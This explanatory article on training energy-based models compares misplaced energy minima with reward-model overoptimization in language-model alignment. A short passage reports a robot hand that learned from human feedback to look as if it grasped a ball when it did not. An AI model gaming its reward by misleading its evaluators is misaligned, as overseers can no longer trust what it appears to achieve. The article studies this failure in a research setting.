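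A longer run brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, and in these tests the answers kept improving. With a short-run energy, a longer run also approaches the equilibrium distribution, but that distribution is wrong. The results differ because most of QAlign's energy is the language model's log probability, which developers train without a sampler, and β limits how far the reward can pull the chain away from the language model's distribution. A β that is too small would still let the chain exploit the reward model's errors.

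Another remedy is to be pessimistic about responses that the reward model has little basis for judging, as conservative objective models are about designs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) treats choosing a response as a statistical problem and emphasizes that no selection method can overcome the limit set by the reward model's accuracy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews earlier work and credits pessimistic adjustments and combinations of several reward models with reducing overoptimization. It also cites a 2023 proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that, for linear rewards, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant responses.

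### How much do more comparisons help?

Aouad and colleagues derived how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the allowed divergence K. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation σ. No method can then gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law from above. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best result is therefore the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt, and the maximum of many bell-curve draws grows very slowly.

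Even if every response suited every prompt (p = 1) and K were unlimited, the gain would be at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests letting the policy's divergence grow in proportion to the logarithm of M as data accumulate.

A real reward model can generalize to responses that nobody compared, so Aouad and colleagues tested the law by experiment. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score rose in line with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, but M and √M fitted much worse in every setting. Growth remained slow when random noise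 reversed a third of the labels, and when the researchers reweighted responses by exp(r/β) instead of taking the best one. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### What more data can and cannot repair

Reward models therefore improve with more data, though slowly, and the range the data cover matters. Suppose the true quality of a response of x hundred words is 4x − x², which peaks at 200 words. A developer fits a straight line to accurate scores for responses spread evenly up to 100 words. The line has a slope of 3, so the reward model favours longer responses without limit. A million more scores in the same range would leave the slope at 3. If the scores were spread evenly up to 400 words, the slope would drop to zero, and a model with a squared term would recover the true curve exactly.

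By contrast, more photographs or more responses of the same quality would not move the misplaced bowl's minimum. Its position at 15.35 follows from the average of the data, the starting point and the ten training steps, not from the number of data points.

Labels make the difference. Take the same bowl and the same misplaced samples, but suppose that someone scores each point x correctly, as −(x − 10)²/2. The energies of any two points differ by

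(x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 2m)/2

so two correct scores at different points are enough to fix m at 10. It doesn't matter how many steps the sampler took to reach those points. In short-run training no one scores the samples, and the rule raises their energy merely because they are samples.

The two failures overlap in regions that neither training process visits, where the values depend on how the network generalizes. A short-run energy can be wrong there for the same reason as a reward model, and also for a reason that doesn't apply to reward models.

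### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Developers of large chatbots usually keep updating the reward model instead of optimizing against a fixed one. Faria and Smith describe the common practice of alternating between training the reward model and training the policy. People compare responses from the current policy, the reward model learns from these comparisons, and the policy then trains against the updated reward model. This keeps the policy from exploiting regions where the reward model has no data.

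Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, if the distances add up, and if the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented case, where d is about 20, four rounds would raise the gain from 5.0 to 12.0. Gao and colleagues expect this prediction to fail when the rounds become very short. Retraining also does not change the part of the error that they attribute to the regressional kind.

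With such retraining, a reward model resembles an energy trained with persistent chains, because the search continues between updates and supplies the training data. Like that energy, the reward model also has a training regime. If it has seen only responses that the policy reached in ordinary training, a much harder search against the final reward model, such as best-of-n with thousands of responses, can again find errors that no comparison has corrected. But as long as people label the responses, a good response keeps its high reward regardless of how the search found it.

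That protection disappears when developers learn a reward without labels, by raising the score of human demonstrations and lowering that of the policy's outputs. This is the maximum-likelihood rule for energy functions with the sign reversed. If the policy has not converged between updates, the learned reward can peak in the wrong place, just as an energy trained with short-run sampling can have its minimum in the wrong place.

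The gold model in these experiments is correct by definition, so the measured decline reflects only the difference between the proxy and its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels may also differ from what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. More comparisons of the hand's behaviour would not correct the reward model if people still could not see that the hand was missing the ball.

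## How can an energy be trained and tested so that its minima can be relied on?

A test for misplaced minima has to search the energy differently from training. Training makes its own search end in the right place, so repeating that search cannot reveal a misplaced minimum. The most thorough tests sample for much longer than training did. Among training methods, the most reliable generate negative samples with very long chains or correct for using shorter ones.

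### Running chains from two starts

Once a chain reaches equilibrium, its statistics no longer depend on where it started, so a developer can start one group of chains from random noise and another from real data, run both, and compare their statistics. As long as the statistics differ, at least one group has not reached equilibrium.

Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane applied this test to their Boltzmann machines. At each step they compared 1,000 samples with real digits by their power spectra, which measure how much coarse and fine detail images contain. They recorded the step at which the two groups' errors merged. To measure the mixing time, they discarded roughly the first 10,000 steps of a long chain, correlated the pixels at one time with the pixels t steps later and fitted

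correlation ≈ A exp(−t/τ)

Reaching equilibrium usually takes a few times τ. τ is treated as a lower bound on the number of steps per update that training needs, and the merging time as a safe upper bound. Because the mixing time grows, a developer has to repeat the measurement during training.

The groups' statistics can match because every chain has fallen into the same bad basin, or because every chain has missed a deep well. If a barrier of 30 energy units surrounds the well, a chain is expected to take on the order of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, steps to enter it, so two groups run for a million steps each would agree without finding it. Groups that differ can also match on a poorly chosen statistic, as when a group of cat images and a group of dog images have the same average brightness.

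Reaching equilibrium doesn't guarantee good samples. Decelle and colleagues trained a machine with persistent chains and ten steps per update. It moved smoothly toward equilibrium, but its equilibrium samples were clearly worse than the best samples from a machine trained with short runs.

Two of their other measures help judge the samples once the chains have merged. One pools 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images and finds each image's nearest neighbour. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the neighbour comes from the image's own set about half the time. The other compresses a file of real images and an equally large file that is half real and half generated. If the mixed file compresses to a smaller size, the generated images lack variety. This measure can detect a machine that produces only well-formed 1s.

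The full two-start test is often too demanding for photographs. Nijkamp and colleagues accepted the results of long chains started at data as approximate equilibrium samples, even when the chains could not move between different kinds of image. Their test shows whether the wells around real photographs contain realistic images, but not whether each well has the right share of the probability.

### Comparing energies and changing the search

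If the learned density equals the data density, long-run samples have the same average energy as the data. Much lower sample energies suggest a mismatch, as in the oversaturated flower images. The comparison is quite sensitive, since averaging over many samples reduces the noise. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian discussed earlier, the energy of one sample has a standard deviation of 39, so the average over 1,000 samples is accurate to about 1.2 units.

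The samples must come from a long run at temperature 1. Nijkamp and colleagues found that a network learns to balance the energies of data and training samples after only a few updates, whether or not the chains converge. Pure descent is also unsuitable because, in the Gaussian, it would end about 1,536 units below a typical sample even when the energy is correct.

An energy can pass this comparison and still be wrong. A constant energy passes because every image has the same value. An energy with two identical wells also passes, even when 90% of the data belong in one and 10% in the other. The average energy is the same in both wells, so the overall average doesn't depend on how the samples divide between them.

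A quicker check changes the number of steps, the step size or the starting point. The results need some care, because a good energy also gives different outputs when a run is unfinished. Take the bowl that short-run training misplaced at 15.35, and a correct bowl with its minimum at 10. Ten steps from 0 end here:

| Distance covered per step | Misplaced bowl | Correct bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the remainder | 10.00 | 6.51 |
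| 20% of the remainder | 13.70 | 8.93 |

The misplaced bowl looks better at the training step size. Doubling the step reveals the fault, because the stronger search moves the point away from the data average. In a sampler, the noise has to change along with the step, because doubling the downhill step alone halves the temperature, which can reduce variety even if the energy is correct.

One can also examine the minima directly. Nijkamp and colleagues collected images from long sampling chains on an energy trained on flowers, sorted them by energy, and grouped two images together if a chain could travel between them with an added pull. The resulting basins contained recognizable kinds of image. This map is the most direct evidence about the minima, but it includes only those the chains found.

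### Settings that keep long runs realistic

The training recipe with which Nijkamp and colleagues obtained realistic long-run images differs from short-run training in three respects:

- The Langevin noise ε is 0.015 per step, for 32-by-32 images with pixel values from −1 to 1.
- Each update takes 100 images from a store of 10,000, which began as noise, and runs them for another 500 steps.
- The network's weights follow ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0005, instead of the popular optimizer Adam.

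The noise size ε should roughly match the standard deviation s of the data in their narrowest direction. Every step adds fresh noise of size ε, so samples can never be narrower than ε. If ε is much smaller than s, sampling is slow, because the chain's position within a well of width s takes about 2s²/ε² steps to decorrelate. That is two steps when ε equals s and 200 when ε is a tenth of s.

Noise also prevents the energy from flattening. Let E(x) = ax²/2 along one direction, where the data have variance s², and start a chain at the data. After one step the variance is

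(1 − ε²a/2)²s² + (variance of the added noise)

Without noise, the step contracts the samples for any moderate positive a, so training flattens the well. With Langevin noise, a flat energy would let the samples spread beyond the data, so training steepens the well. For small steps, the contraction and the spreading balance at a = 1/s², the correct value.

If the chains start from noise images and the added noise is too weak, training doesn't force the energy to form a well, and the energy learns only the path to the data.

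With ε = 0.015, the recipe could also work without a store of images, but each update would then need about 20,000 steps from noise. This figure is plausible because noise alone moves a pixel value by roughly 0.015√K in K steps. That is 0.34 after 500 steps and 2.1 after 20,000, which is about the whole range from black to white. The store spreads these steps over many updates. An image returns once every 100 updates on average and gets 500 steps each time, so it accumulates 20,000 steps in 4,000 updates.

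This shortcut works only if the network changes slowly enough for the stored images to keep up. At higher learning rates, the same procedure gave energies whose long runs failed. Adam also made realistic long runs harder to get, possibly because it rescales the updates, which keeps the weights changing quickly even when the gradients are small.

### Very long chains

Larger datasets made it clear that stored images cause problems whether or not the chains restart. Chains that never restart get stuck and accumulate defects, and 10,000 of them cannot represent the variety of ImageNet. Restarting some of them adds variety but mixes in images that are far from equilibrium. Hill and colleagues solved this for their million-step energies by using two stores. New images from an already trained generator spend 50,000 to 75,000 Langevin steps in a burn-in store of 1,000 images before replacing images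 in the main store, which supplies the negative samples.

They also added two fixed terms to the energy, both of which made very long runs considerably more stable. One is an earlier energy, trained with shorter chains, that tends to pull images toward oversaturation, so the new network has to learn to counteract it. The other is a quadratic penalty on extreme pixel values.

Hill and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ over 125,000 updates. When they left it at its initial value, long chains deteriorated despite the two stores. The long chains used a fixed temperature T of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, so the density whose samples remained fairly realistic is exp(−E/T). Sampling from exp(−E) instead would be far outside the training regime.

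Hill and colleagues call realistic long-run samples necessary but not sufficient for a valid density. A chain may never leave the basin where it started, even in a million steps.

### Cleaning up attacked images

Many uses don't need an energy that is reliable for a million steps. One such use is protecting an image classifier from adversarial changes. Before classification, a Langevin chain starts at the incoming image and runs long enough to remove the attacker's changes, but not long enough to change the depicted object. The defense then averages the classifier's outputs over several such chains.

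The energy that Hill and colleagues trained for chains of about 2,000 steps served this purpose. They tested it against attackers who knew both networks and averaged their gradients over many random chains. On CIFAR-10, attackers could change each value by up to 8/255 of its range:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling with this energy | 79.0% | 56.7% |
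| Sampling with an earlier energy, stable for 100,000 steps | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The energy trained for medium-length chains therefore resisted attacks about as well as the one that was stable for much longer, though it lost more accuracy on ordinary images. It was also easier to train on large datasets. On ImageNet, with a smaller attack limit of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 41.8%, and it fell to 38% when the attackers used four times as many steps and more chains. Hill and colleagues describe the two figures as consistent, but they differ by about three standard errors.

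They also tried a network trained to remove noise from images, using its smallest noise level. Long sampling runs quickly oversaturated ordinary photographs, so the classifier lost accuracy before the defence could help. Training such a network involves no sampling chains, so there is no chain length to adjust.

Methods used elsewhere are similar to training an energy for the length of the intended search. Puzzle solvers use randomized descent and a convergence loss, and models that score designs use conservative training. A KL penalty on a language model instead limits how far the search can go.

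### Shorter chains with a noisy image as a guide

Diffusion recovery likelihood avoids most of the long run by giving each chain a hint. Training adds noise of size σ to a data point y to get x̃, and asks the energy to recover y from it. The negative samples come from

p(y | x̃) ∝ exp(−E(y) − ‖y − x̃‖²/(2σ²))

The added term keeps the chain near x̃. It has no trainable parameters, so the learning rule remains the difference between the gradients on data and on samples.

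For data that form two equal bell curves of width 1, centred at −5 and 5, the barrier between the wells is 11.8 units high, which multiplies the expected waiting time by about 130,000. At the top of the barrier, the second derivative of the energy is −24. The added term adds 1/σ² to this derivative, so for σ below 0.204 the combined energy has a single well for any x̃, and the chain has no barrier to cross.

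With so little noise, a single energy cannot turn pure noise into an image, so developers train a sequence of energies, from clean data to pure noise. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) describes this method and states that it still gives an unbiased estimate of the true parameters.

*Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2020) reports faithful long-run samples with a thousand noise levels. Hill and colleagues dispute this claim because the test never sampled from any single energy for long.

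### Why gradients can misjudge distant modes

When σ is very small, the recovery distribution is nearly a Gaussian centred at x̃ − σ²∇E(x̃), so training depends on the energy almost entirely through its gradient. The same is true of methods that match gradients directly, such as the denoising used in diffusion models.

Matching gradients barely constrains the relative weight of separate modes (the peaks of the density). If 90% of the data belong to the bell curve at −5 and 10% to the one at 5, the correct energy is lower at the left minimum by ln 9, or 2.2 units. A wrong energy that makes the two wells equally deep has practically the same gradients near either minimum, because adding a constant to a well doesn't change its slope. The gradients differ only in a narrow region around the midpoint, and only about one data point in 300,000 falls within half a unit of the midpoint.

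Averaged over the data, the squared difference between the gradients is about 0.00001, while the average squared gradient is 1. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct density to the wrong one is 0.37, a large error that training on gradients can hardly detect. Each well of the learned energy may therefore be in the right place while comparisons between wells are meaningless.

*Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (Yu, OuYang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding more noise doesn't ensure that the clean energy gives separate modes the right relative weights. Noise merges the modes, so the gradients depend on their relative weights and the noisy energies may have the right balance. But the gradient loss doesn't transfer that balance to the clean energy, except through parameters that the network shares across noise levels.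 In the paper's tests on two bell curves, the error still grew as the curves moved apart. A diffusion model can nevertheless generate the modes in the right proportions, because each sample moves toward one of them while the noise is still high.

### Weighting chains that cannot cross

Persistent chains can give wrong estimates of the wells' relative weights. Suppose that 500 chains sit in each of two wells and none can cross. The left well holds 90% of the data but only 50% of the samples, so training lowers its energy. Because no chains cross, the mismatch remains, and training keeps lowering the left well even after the energy difference reaches the correct 2.2 units.

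Jarzynski reweighting corrects for this by giving each chain a weight. When an update changes the energy from E to E′, the weight of a chain at x is multiplied by

exp(E(x) − E′(x))

This is the ratio of the new density to the old one, apart from a constant that cancels in averages. The chain then continues with a sampler for E′. In the example, once the left well has dropped by ln 9, each chain there has a weight of 9. The left well then holds 90% of the total weight, so training stops in the right place even though no chain has moved between the wells. *Efficient Training of Energy-Based Models Using Jarzynski Equality* (Carbone et al., 2023) applies this idea to neural energies, with a further correction for Langevin steps of finite size.

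Weighting reduces the information in the samples. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights), which here is 610 for the 1,000 chains. If a few chains acquire nearly all the weight, the averages become unreliable. Reweighting also cannot correct a spurious well that no chain has entered.

### Learning energy differences by classification

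Yu and colleagues avoid chains by treating the task as classification. If a classifier learns to tell samples of density A from samples of density B, its best possible output is log A − log B, so it can measure differences in energy.

One older approach compares nearby points at the same noise level. To relate two distant modes, it must sum differences across the region between them, where there are almost no training examples. Another compares the same point at different noise levels, but this fails when real data lie where the noisier distribution has almost no samples.

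The new method changes the point and the noise level together. It pairs a noisy image with a slightly more or less noisy version of it, and the classifier is trained to identify their order. To compare two photographs, one can imagine adding noise to each until both are pure noise, whose density is known exactly, and summing the energy differences along both paths. Every point on these paths is typical of its noise level, so there are plenty of training examples there.

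Yu and colleagues tested this on a mixture of 100 narrow Gaussians centred on digit images, each with a variance of 0.01 in all 784 dimensions. If the Gaussians have equal weights and don't overlap, the lowest possible average of −log p is about −688. Their method reached −681.0, compared with −606.8 for a method that compares only noise levels and −535.5 for matching gradients by denoising. Dual score matching, which matches gradients in both the image and the noise level, reached a slightly better −684.0 but took about twice as long per training step.

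On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet photographs, a version that also used denoising reached 2.94 bits per pixel value, compared with 3.36 for dual score matching (lower is better). Like the likelihoods of the Boltzmann machines, this figure depends on an estimate of Z. Yu and colleagues tested sampling on a smaller scale, running Langevin dynamics on the final energy for two simplified molecules described by 15 and 30 numbers and comparing the result with reference data. On the larger molecule, their method was about as accurate as a competitor that needed roughly twice the training time.

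They caution that energies trained by classification alone can have accurate values but poor gradients, which is a problem for descent because it uses only gradients. Gradient matching has nearly the opposite problem, so their strongest results come from combining the two kinds of training.

### Making data points resting points

Two methods from 2025 shape the gradient between noise and data. *Equilibrium Matching* trains the gradient on blends of a noise image and a photograph. The target gradient points from the photograph toward the noise and shrinks to zero as the blend approaches the photograph, which encourages descent to stop at real images. *Energy Matching* uses a single energy whose gradient moves samples from noise toward the data. Near the data, this energy must also define a valid equilibrium density.

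Both designs address a fault of short-run training, which is that the energy may still slope at the data. But a zero gradient at each photograph does not determine the relative depths of the wells. The blends also leave much of the image space uncovered, so a search that starts elsewhere could still find spurious minima.

### Controlling the temperature during training

A Boltzmann machine's sampling chains can freeze as its weights grow. If the total input to a unit favours one state by an energy of 10, the unit takes the other state about 0.005% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.7% of the time at temperature 2. Once the chains freeze, the negative samples hardly change, and the weights may keep drifting in one direction.

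*Thermodynamic Regulation of Finite-Time Gibbs Training in Energy-Based Models* (Süleymanoğlu, 2026) uses two terms to adjust the temperature. The first raises it when the fraction of units that change state falls below its recent average, and the second raises it when data and samples differ in average free energy. The recent average follows the current value, so the first term may respond little if the units freeze slowly.

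In tests on handwritten digits, the effective sample size in the estimate of Z rose from 65 to 311, out of 3,900 chains. The average log-likelihood of test images rose from −714 to −685, but a well-chosen fixed temperature gave −689, and the difference between −685 and −689 is within the variation between runs. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, all three models did worse than one that gives every black-and-white image the same probability, which would score −543. The experiment is therefore evidence that the estimate of Z became more stable, but not that the model learned a good energy.

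The table compares the methods for which published results give enough detail:

| Method | What it trains on | Cost per update | Long-run test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent chains with matched noise (Nijkamp and colleagues) | Stored images that continue between updates | 500 Langevin steps | Yes | Realistic images, judged by eye |
| Two stores (Hill and colleagues) | Images with at least 50,000 earlier steps | 100 steps in each store | Yes, up to a million steps | Mostly realistic, some oversaturation |
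| Diffusion recovery likelihood | Data recovered from noisier versions | A short chain at one noise level | Disputed | Good images from the full sequence, but the six-level version failed a long run |
| Spatiotemporal differences (Yu and colleagues) | Pairs of points at different noise levels | No chain | Langevin sampling on small molecules | Accurate densities, sometimes poor gradients |
| Temperature control (Süleymanoğlu) | Persistent chains at a varying temperature | One Gibbs step | No | Steadier estimate of Z, low likelihood |
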